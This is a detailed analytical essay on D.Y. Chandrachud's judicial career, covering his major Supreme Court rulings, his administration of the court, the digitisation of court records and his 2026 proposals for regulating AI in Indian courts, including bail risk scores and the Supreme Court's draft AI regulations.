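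The government gave two reasons for secrecy. It said that bonds would draw donations out of the cash economy, and Chandrachud answered that other methods could do this with less harm to voters' rights. It also said that donors needed privacy to avoid reprisals by rival parties. He took this more seriously, since his own 2017 opinion on privacy supported it, and accepted that people may keep their political affiliations private. Because donors' right to privacy conflicted with voters' right to information, he asked whether the scheme limited each no more than necessary. He found that it did not, because it gave donors complete privacy and left voters with no information, even about donations large enough to buy influence. He also struck down unlimited corporate giving, partly because it let loss-making companies donate, and such companies are more likely to be fronts for someone else's money.

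The judges ordered the bank to stop selling bonds and to give the Election Commission the date, buyer and value of every bond bought since 12 April 2019 (ISAS, 2024). The bank asked for time until the end of June. Chandrachud's bench gave it one day, and the lists became public in March 2024, weeks before a general election. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had received about half the money. The largest buyer of bonds was a lottery company.

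Law and Other Things' *Evaluating the Electoral Bonds Judgment* contrasts the decision favourably with *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the United States Supreme Court removed limits on corporate election spending. Scholars have questioned parts of the reasoning, including its leap from the privacy of political affiliation to the privacy of donations (Jain and Chaturvedi, *Ends and Means*, 2024). The more common complaint is that Chandrachud's bench refused in August 2024 to order an investigation into whether companies had bought favours. The bench said that complainants should first use the ordinary criminal process. Madan Lokur, a retired Supreme Court judge, told The Wire that the court should have found out where shell companies and loss-making firms got the money they donated. But the case had been about the validity of a law, and the lists gave police, journalists and voters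 what they needed to ask that question themselves. The electoral bonds judgment remains the strongest of his term and the most damaging to the government.

### Jammu and Kashmir

Two months earlier, Chandrachud had ruled for the government in a case that mattered even more to it. Article 370 of the Constitution gave Jammu and Kashmir, India's only Muslim-majority state, its own constitution and limited Parliament's power there. The President could end this arrangement only on the recommendation of the state's Constituent Assembly, which had dissolved in 1957 without making one.

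The government got around this in August 2019, in steps that Chandrachud set out in *In Re* (2023). The state's elected government fell in June 2018 and its legislature was dissolved that November, so Parliament was exercising the legislature's powers. On 5 August 2019 the President issued an order under which "Constituent Assembly" in Article 370 would mean "Legislative Assembly". Parliament, acting in place of the state legislature, then recommended ending Article 370, and the President declared it ended the next day. Parliament also split the state into two union territories, Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh. The central government has far more control over a union territory than over a state.

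Five judges upheld the end of Jammu and Kashmir's special status on 11 December 2023. Chandrachud wrote 352 of the judgment's 476 pages for himself and two others, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Abrogation of Article 370*. He held that the state had kept no sovereignty after joining India, and that Article 370 was temporary, as its place in a part of the Constitution headed "Temporary, Transitional and Special Provisions" suggests. He rejected the redefinition of "Constituent Assembly" as "Legislative Assembly", calling it a back-door amendment. This did not change the result, because he also held that after the Constituent Assembly dissolved, the President could end Article 370 without anyone's recommendation.

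That last step is the hardest to accept. Under the text, the recommendation "shall be necessary", and Chandrachud's reading removes that condition because the government could no longer meet it. The petitioners' reading is awkward too, because it makes a provision labelled temporary permanent by accident. Neither side could point to words that deal with the assembly's dissolution. But when a constitution requires local consent and has no provision for replacing it, giving the whole decision to the central government is not the obvious solution.

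The judges did not decide whether Parliament may turn a whole state into union territories. The Solicitor General, a senior government lawyer, promised that Jammu and Kashmir would become a state again, so they upheld only the separation of Ladakh. They ordered elections by 30 September 2024, according to SCC Online's *50th Chief Justice of India Dr D.Y. Chandrachud Retires*. Voting finished on 1 October and an opposition party won. Lokur argues that the judges "ducked" a question squarely before them and left every other state exposed to the same treatment. Chandrachud told the BBC in February 2025 that the court had accepted an "unconditional" undertaking, ThePrint reported. The government had not yet honoured that undertaking, fourteen months after the judgment. He also cited the opposition's victory as proof that democracy had succeeded there. That is fair as far as the voting goes, but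 the victory does not show whether Parliament had the power to abolish the state.

### Same-sex marriage

On 17 October 2023 Chandrachud was in the minority in a major case heard by a bench he had chosen. Same-sex couples had asked the court to read the Special Marriage Act of 1954, which lets people of different religions marry, to cover any two spouses. All five judges refused, agreeing that the Constitution contains no fundamental right to marry. Chandrachud explained that striking down the Act would harm interfaith couples, and that rewriting it would mean rewriting the laws on inheritance, adoption and divorce that depend on it.

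He and Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul would nevertheless have recognised civil unions. Chandrachud reasoned that the freedom to choose a partner has little value if the relationship has no legal recognition when one partner falls ill, dies or earns a pension. Heterosexual couples can get this recognition by marrying. Because same-sex couples cannot, he found that the state was discriminating by sexual orientation and had a duty to recognise their unions. He would also have let unmarried couples, including same-sex ones, adopt jointly.

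Justice S. Ravindra Bhat, writing for himself and Hima Kohli, agreed that couples may live together free from violence and interference. He did not accept that this obliges the state to create a new legal status, which he thought only a legislature could design. P. S. Narasimha agreed with Bhat, giving his view a majority.

Bhat's criticism had merit, because Chandrachud said that judges were not equipped to redesign marriage law and then proposed a union whose contents he left to a government committee. The majority's position has a more serious weakness, because Bhat accepted that excluding same-sex couples from benefits tied to marriage harmed them unfairly but ordered no remedy. The couples made this contradiction central to their request for a review, which the court refused in January 2025.

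The ruling changed little in practice. The judges confirmed that transgender people in heterosexual relationships can marry under existing law. The government set up the committee it had promised. In 2024, the government advised officials and banks that same-sex partners could share a ration card and open joint accounts. Speaking in Washington a week after the judgment, Chandrachud said he stood by his opinion.

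### The backlog

At his farewell Chandrachud said that people had filed 111,000 cases in his two years and the court had disposed of 107,000, according to Argus News' *Want To Tell You The Raw Data*. The number of pending cases depends on what one counts. When he took office the court published only registered cases. It then began to include unregistered and defective filings, which made the backlog appear to jump by thousands within weeks. Supreme Court Observer's figures allow a comparison on each basis:

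| Pending in the Supreme Court | Near the start of his term | 10 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered cases | 69,598 (November 2022) | 66,193 |
| All matters, including unregistered and defective | 78,400 (January 2023) | 82,445 |

The registered backlog fell by about 5 per cent, while the total backlog rose by about 5 per cent. The rise matches Chandrachud's farewell figures, in which 4,000 more cases came in than went out.

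Chandrachud claimed instead that the total had fallen by more than 11,000, from about 93,000. But his starting figure was for 1 January 2022, ten months before he became Chief Justice, and Supreme Court Observer found no public record to check it against. If the figure is right, the entire fall happened by January 2023, mostly under his predecessors.

Chandrachud can more plausibly claim credit for the court's higher output. The court disposed of 52,200 cases in 2023, up from 39,800 in 2022, and worked slightly faster in 2024. He set up special benches for neglected categories such as tax, land acquisition and death-penalty appeals, and made lawyers request urgent hearings online instead of queuing before his bench each morning. A week of settlement hearings in 2024 closed 925 cases. However, the pandemic had lowered the earlier figures, and the data do not show how much of the increase came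 from his methods rather than from the return to normal work or the efforts of some thirty other judges.

A Chief Justice does not control how many cases are filed. According to Supreme Court Observer, monthly filings mostly stayed between 4,000 and 5,000 under Chandrachud and his successor, Khanna, but exceeded 7,500 at the end of Khanna's term. By November 2025 the backlog had passed 90,000 cases.

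Chandrachud wrote 612 judgments and sat on 1,274 benches across all eight of his years at the Supreme Court, according to Supreme Court Observer. SCC Online puts the number of judgments at "more than 590".

### Who hears which case

On 5 December 2023, a case about the government's delays in appointing judges was taken off Justice Kaul's list. Kaul, then the second most senior judge, told the lawyers in court that he had not removed it, that he was sure the Chief Justice knew about it, and that "some things are best left unsaid."

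The next day Dushyant Dave, a senior advocate, published an open letter to Chandrachud. Dave (2023) relied on the court's 2017 handbook, under which a case normally stays with the senior judge who first heard it and passes to the junior judge on that bench only if the senior one is unavailable. He wrote that cases about human rights, free speech and democracy were being moved to other benches while the first judge was still available. He did not name the cases because many were pending. He also said that lawyers had asked months earlier to meet the Chief Justice, without success.

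On 7 December, the news site Article 14 published *Contrary To SC’s Rules Of Assignment, At Least 8 Politically Sensitive Cases* (Das, 2023), which traced eight cases that had reached Justice Bela Trivedi in four months. Trivedi had been law secretary in Gujarat when Narendra Modi ran the state. One of the cases was the bail application of Umar Khalid, an activist in jail since 2020 over riots in Delhi. The application first went to Justice A. S. Bopanna, then in August to Justice Aniruddha Bose, with Trivedi as the junior judge, and in October to a bench led by Trivedi. The bail case of Mahesh Raut, a Bhima Koregaon defendant, also moved from Bose to Trivedi, although Bose had already freed two of Raut's co-accused.

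The court's registry replied on 8 December that a case follows the judge it has been assigned to and that it would not allow "bench hunting", Bar & Bench reported. Chandrachud answered on 14 December, when a lawyer for the opposition politician Satyendar Jain objected to Trivedi hearing Jain's bail case. "It is very easy to fling allegations and letters," he said, as quoted in NDTV's *Easy To Fling Allegations* (2023). He explained that Bopanna had been on medical leave since the Diwali holiday in November and had released his unfinished cases, and that Trivedi had heard Jain's case with him. The president of the Supreme Court's bar association sided with Chandrachud and accused writers of open letters of seeking publicity, according to Verdictum's *Surprising That Advocates Seek Listing Of Cases Before A Specific Judge*.

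The explanation is convincing for Jain's case, but that case was not among the eight. Khalid's case was moved from Bopanna in August, long before the illness, and several others were moved from Bose, who was at work. Chandrachud never publicly explained those transfers.

The evidence of motive is weaker than the evidence of irregular listing. In one of the eight cases, Trivedi's bench refused to lift an order protecting an opposition politician from a federal investigation. But her bench had a reputation for refusing bail, and Bar & Bench later counted four sensitive cases that applicants had withdrawn from her bench. Khalid withdrew his case in February 2024.

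Supreme Court Observer's *Master of the Roster* found that seniority, expertise and future rank did not explain how Chandrachud chose judges for the 18 Constitution Bench cases heard between March 2023 and May 2024. He led every bench. Justice Manoj Misra sat on 16, while 11 judges then at the court had sat on none. Lalit, in his 74 days as Chief Justice, had given all 30 judges a place on a Constitution Bench and let each of the six most senior lead one. The same-sex marriage case shows that Chandrachud did not always pick benches that agreed with him, but he published no reasons for his choices, which made suspicions about them hard to disprove.

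The appointments case never came back to court. According to Lokur, Chandrachud said in an interview on leaving office that judges should not deal with appointments through litigation. If that was his view, Lokur argued, he should have put it to Kaul and let Kaul's bench decide.

### The Prime Minister's visit

On 11 September 2024 Modi joined prayers for Ganesh Chaturthi, a Hindu festival, at Chandrachud's official residence. The Prime Minister's Office (2024) publicised the visit the same day, and video of the two men praying together spread quickly. Lawyers and opposition politicians objected that the government is the court's biggest litigant and that Chandrachud decided which judges heard its cases. The Wire reported that Devendra Fadnavis, a BJP leader, told reporters that Chief Justices had attended iftar parties, which break the daily Ramadan fast, held by earlier prime ministers.

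In October, Chandrachud called the objections "unnecessary, unwarranted and illogical" (The News Minute, *CJI DY Chandrachud defends PM Modi’s visit to his house*). In November, he said that judges and ministers meet regularly at state occasions and talk about "life and society in general", not cases (Rediff, *Nothing wrong in PM visiting my home*, 2024). He added that "deals are never cut like this" (Business Today, *Deals are never cut like this*, 2024).

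Nobody has produced evidence of a deal, so that was the easier charge for him to answer. Lokur, who celebrates the same festival, said he would not have invited any politician. He saw no harm in judges and politicians meeting at official functions, or even at a wedding, but thought high court chief justices might now feel free to socialise with the politicians who govern their states. Fadnavis's comparison is weaker than it looks, because an iftar for many guests is a public reception and this was a private ceremony that one guest filmed and broadcast.

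### Assessments and retirement

Admirers and critics agree that he worked hard. *Justice DY Chandrachud* (2024), published in Organiser, a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement, praised his intellectual depth, progressive judgments and modernisation of the courts. Lokur credited him with deciding more Constitution Bench cases than any other Chief Justice, but called his record as an administrator "not good at all". He also regretted that Chandrachud never took up the challenge to the Citizenship Amendment Act of 2019, which eases citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries. Lokur was one of four judges who publicly protested about the roster in 2018, so he already had settled views on the subject. Dave was harsher, telling The Wire that Chandrachud was the media's favourite judge but had "failed miserably" as Chief Justice.

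Supreme Court Observer's *And it's a wrap* called Chandrachud's "a conflicted legacy" and cited a researcher's complaint that liberal language sometimes preceded illiberal results. That complaint fits the Article 370 judgment but not the electoral bonds one. His handling of the roster is the more serious fault, because he had two years to publish a rule for assigning cases and needed no colleague's vote to do so.

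Former Supreme Court judges may not argue cases in Indian courts. Chandrachud became a Distinguished Professor at National Law University Delhi in May 2025, and NLU Delhi's *Hon’ble (Dr.) Justice D.Y. Chandrachud* lists him on its faculty. That July he appeared before a parliamentary committee on a bill to hold national and state elections together. He had advised that holding them together was constitutional but that the bill gave the Election Commission too much discretion. He also published a collection of speeches, *Why the Constitution Matters*, and discussed it with Vaishnav on a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Vaishnav and Chandrachud, 2025, *The Court and the Republic*). He was still giving public lectures in November 2026.

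## Court technology and artificial intelligence, 2013 to 2026

### Scanning the records at Allahabad

When Chandrachud became Chief Justice of the Allahabad High Court in 2013, it was running short of space for the files of decided cases, and staff struggled to find the ones they needed. He proposed scanning about one crore (10 million) of these files in a single year. The court calculated on its website that this meant scanning 500 million pages, at about 50 pages a file. Staff would have to prepare some 35,000 files a day to finish in 286 working days.

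The court hired a contractor, Stock Holding Corporation of India, and took over a neighbouring building whose basement had been flooded for ten years, with water up to five feet deep. T. S. Thakur, then Chief Justice of India, opened the finished centre on 12 March 2016, two months before Chandrachud left for Delhi. The new project was then only a pilot. The court had scanned about 70,000 files, apparently at an older centre. At the planned rate, scanning that many would have taken two days.

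The rest took far longer than a year. By October 2020 the court had scanned 3.3 million files, a third of the total, according to Bar and Bench's *Allahabad High Court undertakes digitization of its judicial records*. A presentation by the Allahabad High Court (2023) put the figure at 6.7 million by June 2023. Those files averaged 67 pages, so the job was about a third bigger than Chandrachud had assumed. By February 2025 the court had digitized 535 million pages, according to *Slow pace of digitization* (2025), a government answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. That exceeds the original estimate for all ten million files, but at 67 pages each it would cover only eight million, and it may include newer cases.

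The official figures also conflict. In March 2023 the government told the Rajya Sabha that the Allahabad High Court had scanned 197 million pages (*Digitisation of High Court records*, 2023). Three months later the court reported 448 million, but it could not have scanned the additional pages in that time even at Chandrachud's planned rate.

The Allahabad High Court had scanned more than a quarter of all the pages digitised by India's high courts, according to the government's 2025 count. In his tribute, Govind Mathur credits Chandrachud with large-scale digitisation. That fairly describes what Chandrachud started, but his successors did nearly all the scanning. Their work is hard to undo because the court destroys the paper once staff have checked a scan, and it had done this for 6.3 million files by mid-2023.

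### The e-Committee

The law ministry set up the e-Committee in 2004, on a proposal from the then Chief Justice, to oversee the computerisation of India's courts. The Supreme Court e-Committee's *Digital Courts Vision & Roadmap* (2022) describes the division of work. The e-Committee sets policy and decides the system's general design, and the National Informatics Centre, a government agency, develops the software. Each high court has a computer committee that carries out the project in its own state, while the Department of Justice obtains the money and monitors how the courts spend it. As chairman of the e-Committee, Chandrachud could therefore decide how a computerised court should be designed, but he had no power to make a high court run one.

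Chandrachud had joined the e-Committee by February 2017. It is unclear when he became chairman, but the e-Committee's *Composition of eCommittee as on 28th April 2020* (2020) lists him in that post. The Chief Justice of India is the committee's patron-in-chief, so another judge normally chairs it. According to Bar and Bench's *Law Minister Kiren Rijiju commends CJI DY Chandrachud for his work*, Rijiju asked Chandrachud to stay on as chairman after he became Chief Justice, and he agreed. He then held the committee's top two positions, patron-in-chief and chairman.

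### Hearings on screen

Before the pandemic, Chandrachud had argued for putting hearings online. In *Swapnil Tripathi v. Supreme Court of India* (2018), he and two colleagues approved the live-streaming of important cases. His concurring opinion treated streaming as an extension of the old rule that courts sit in public, since few Indians can travel to Delhi and courtroom space is limited. He proposed excluding some hearings, including family disputes and sexual assault cases. The Supreme Court did not begin regular streaming until September 2022, shortly before he became Chief Justice. By December 2024, at least nine of the 25 high courts were also streaming, according to the Press Information Bureau's *E-Courts Mission Mode Project* (2024).

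Video hearings spread much faster because the pandemic closed the courtrooms. On 6 April 2020 Chandrachud sat on the three-judge bench that authorised them across the country and let each high court make its own rules. By the end of October 2024, district courts had heard 24.8 million cases by video and high courts 9 million, according to the Press Information Bureau. The Supreme Court had held more than 754,000 video hearings by June 2024.

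The pandemic did more than any judge to produce those totals. Chandrachud's own contribution is easier to see afterwards, when some high courts were going back to holding all hearings in person. The e-Committee could only recommend that courts offer video hearings, but in October 2023 a bench he led ordered that no high court could refuse one to a lawyer or litigant who wanted it.

### The 2022 plan and its budget

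In June 2020 the e-Committee asked experts from three Indian organisations, Agami, DAKSH and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, to plan the third phase of the eCourts Project. The first two phases had mostly paid for computers, network connections and case-tracking software. The planners thought that Phase III should also change procedures, because scanning an unnecessary form does not eliminate it. They proposed that the e-Committee build shared foundations, such as common data standards, on which high courts and outside developers could create services to suit local needs.

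Artificial intelligence had a small part in the plan. The planners wanted software to compare the calendars of the people involved in a case and recommend a hearing date. They also proposed help desks, called e-Sewa Kendras, for people who could not use the online services, and data links between the courts, police, prisons and legal aid offices. Those links could release prisoners sooner by replacing paper bail orders with electronic ones, but they would also combine sensitive records on a scale that Chandrachud had worried about in his privacy opinion. The plan called for data-governance rules to address this risk, but the courts had not yet written them.

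The cabinet approved Phase III in September 2023 with a four-year budget of 7,210 crore rupees (72.1 billion), more than four times that of Phase II. Of this, 53.57 crore, less than 1 per cent, was for AI, blockchain and other new technologies. Scanning remained a much larger task, as 21 high courts had digitised 5.9 per cent of their old records before the phase began, according to a government reply reported by Bar and Bench.

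### The AI tools

Indian courts use AI mainly to turn speech into text, translate, search and check paperwork. Several judges had a hand in introducing the tools, and Chandrachud is responsible for only some of them:

| Tool | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| SUVAS | Translates judgments between English and Indian languages | The Supreme Court under Chief Justice S. A. Bobde, 2019 |
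| SUPACE | Extracts facts from a case file and helps with research | A committee under Justice L. Nageswara Rao, 2021 |
| Live transcription | Produces a written record of oral argument | Chandrachud as Chief Justice, from February 2023 |
| Defect checker | Looks for mistakes in new filings | The Supreme Court, with the engineering institute IIT Madras |
| LegRAA | Helps judges find and analyse legal material | The e-Committee |
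| SHRUTI and PANINI | Take dictation and translate, within the judges' software | The e-Committee |

The Supreme Court's registry, its administrative office, checks each new petition for defects such as a missing signature or an unreadable annexure, and returns defective petitions for correction. A modest tool like the defect checker can save days by finding these mistakes before the lawyer files, without assessing the merits of the case.

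There is little evidence of how well the tools work. In late 2025 Arjun Ram Meghwal, the junior law minister, told Parliament that they were still in a controlled pilot and that the e-Committee had found no systemic bias, according to NDTV's *Chief Justice Surya Kant Reconstitutes Supreme Court AI Committee*. He also listed translation errors and privacy among the judiciary's concerns, and said that people still had to check the output. An error rate would have been more useful than an assurance about bias, because an unbiased translation tool can still make errors that change a judgment's meaning, such as leaving out the word "not".

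### Two speeches on AI

In April 2024, as Chief Justice, Chandrachud spoke about AI at an India-Singapore judicial conference. He treated its use in deciding cases as an open question that courts could no longer avoid, and gave two examples from 2023. A judge in Colombia had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs. In India, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court had asked it about the law on bail for people accused of cruel assaults. Chitkara refused bail and said the chatbot's answer had not determined his decision. Chandrachud also warned that AI could divide legal help into two tiers, with wealthy clients getting good tools and everyone else getting inferior ones.

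In a speech at a legal technology summit in Delhi on 28 November 2026, he gave firmer answers, saying that the best use of AI in a court was "the boring one", according to IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026). He wanted machines to transcribe, translate, list cases and check filings so that judges could spend their time deciding. To show the burden on judges, he cited 56.4 million pending cases, only 15 judges for every million people, and about 2,200 cases for each district judge, according to Jagran's *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम* (2026), a Hindi report of the speech.

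Recent mistakes help explain the firmer tone. A trial court in Andhra Pradesh and a tribunal had relied on judgments that AI had made up, so the errors had reached judges' orders as well as lawyers' petitions. Chandrachud said that a person must verify every citation and translation, and compared an unchecked translation of a judgment to a rumour about it. He also wanted India to build its own legal databases and AI models.

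He then set out five tests for any AI tool in a courtroom, which Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reports:

1. Human beings keep control of judicial decisions.
2. Courts do not use AI probability scores where someone's liberty is at stake.
3. Courts tell litigants whenever they use AI in their case.
4. The technology reaches people who have no digital access.
5. Secure systems and sovereign databases protect sensitive court data.

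A tool that fails even one of these, he said, has no place in court.

Some routine uses of AI also affect liberty, which complicates the first test. Chandrachud counts listing as routine work, but a program that ranks urgent cases could determine whether a prisoner's bail hearing happens this week or next month. Complaints about his own roster concerned which judge heard a case and when. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) quotes Eklavya Dwivedi, a Supreme Court advocate, who thinks AI could make listing more transparent by applying the same criteria to every case. AI could do this if the court published the criteria.

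### Testing a bail score

A bail risk score estimates how likely an accused person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Software calculates it by comparing the person with thousands of earlier defendants, using facts such as age, the current charge and past convictions. Courts in parts of the United States use scores like this. The best known product is COMPAS, a commercial one that estimates the chance of reoffending.

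A careful developer could satisfy four of Chandrachud's five tests. The judge would still make the decision, the court would tell the accused about the score, the accused would not need a phone or an internet connection, and the data could stay on the court's own servers. Only the second test rules out the score, however accurate the software becomes. It needs its own justification because it bans a whole category of tools, while the other four only set conditions on how a court uses them.

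The best evidence against a ban is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), for which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several years of New York City arrests. Comparing the model with judges is hard because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled if released. To get around this, the researchers relied on the fact that similar cases went to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. They estimated that a court following the model could jail up to 42 per cent fewer people with no rise in crime, which they defined to include missed court dates. About three-quarters of India's prisoners are awaiting trial, so even a fraction of that improvement would free a great many people.

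That result comes from a simulation, and real courts have done worse. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only a little and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. A model built on New York's records also might not work in Uttar Pradesh.

Indian judges deciding bail already consider probabilities. They ask whether the accused is likely to flee or interfere with witnesses, and they usually answer from experience and instinct. Chandrachud therefore cannot object simply that bail should not depend on probabilities. His better argument is about accountability. "The decision and the reasons for it must belong to the judge," he said, according to IANS, and he pointed out that an appeal court cannot hold a language model to account. This argument is persuasive against a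 secret commercial formula, but less so against a short published one, which an appeal court could examine more easily than a judge's instinct.

His judgment on indirect discrimination in the army also suggests an argument against scores that give credit for a steady job and a fixed address. Such scores apply one rule to everybody but still keep more poor people in jail. Judges who ask about jobs and addresses make the same error, but a score would repeat it in every court that used it.

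Together these are good reasons not to use a score to keep anyone in jail. They are much weaker reasons to ban a score used only to recommend release, with the judge free to disagree. The second test, as reported, makes no exception for this use, and I expect the ban to do the most harm here.

### The 2026 draft regulations

In December 2025 Chief Justice Surya Kant reconstituted the Supreme Court's AI committee under Justice P. S. Narasimha. Its members include Anoop Chitkara, the judge who had consulted ChatGPT about bail. On 3 June 2026 the court published the committee's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* and invited comments.

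The draft, which Chandrachud mentioned in his speech, covers all five of his subjects. It came out five months before the speech, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced it. Surya Kant had taken a similar position in Moscow that June, saying AI cannot determine outcomes or judge a witness's credibility, according to The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026).

The draft is closest to Chandrachud's tests in its treatment of risk scores. It prohibits them "for any purpose in Court processes", including bail, and no authority may relax the ban. The ban goes further than his second test because it also covers the credibility of witnesses and applies even where nobody's liberty is at stake. Supreme Court Observer notes that the European Union's AI Act instead allows many judicial uses of AI under strict conditions.

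The two are also close on secure data. Under the draft, courts could not send sensitive records to outside systems without written permission, and vendors handling such records would have to run their software on court premises or in a sovereign cloud. But the draft does not require the models themselves to be Indian.

The other three tests are stricter than the draft:

- **Human decisions.** No judge may decide a case on AI output alone, but a judge may take AI advice even on a sentence. Chandrachud wants a person to verify every output. Under the draft, an officer can skip verification by recording reasons in writing, and approved administrative tools need no prior check.
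- **Disclosure.** Courts must inform the parties when a tool "materially assists" in work that may affect their proceedings, whereas Chandrachud would tell them whenever a court uses AI in their case. Lawyers would have to declare their own use of it.
- **Access.** Courts must pay attention to the digital divide, but the draft does not guarantee an offline alternative except when a system fails.

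Chandrachud would keep a tool out until it passes every test, whereas under the draft, courts should presume in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone who refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. A busy registry will find it easier to approve a doubtful tool than to write reasons for refusing it.

The association of advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court urged caution in July, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The AI rules were still a draft in late November, Jagran reported. A final version would not bind every court at once, because the chief justice of each high court would choose when it takes effect there.
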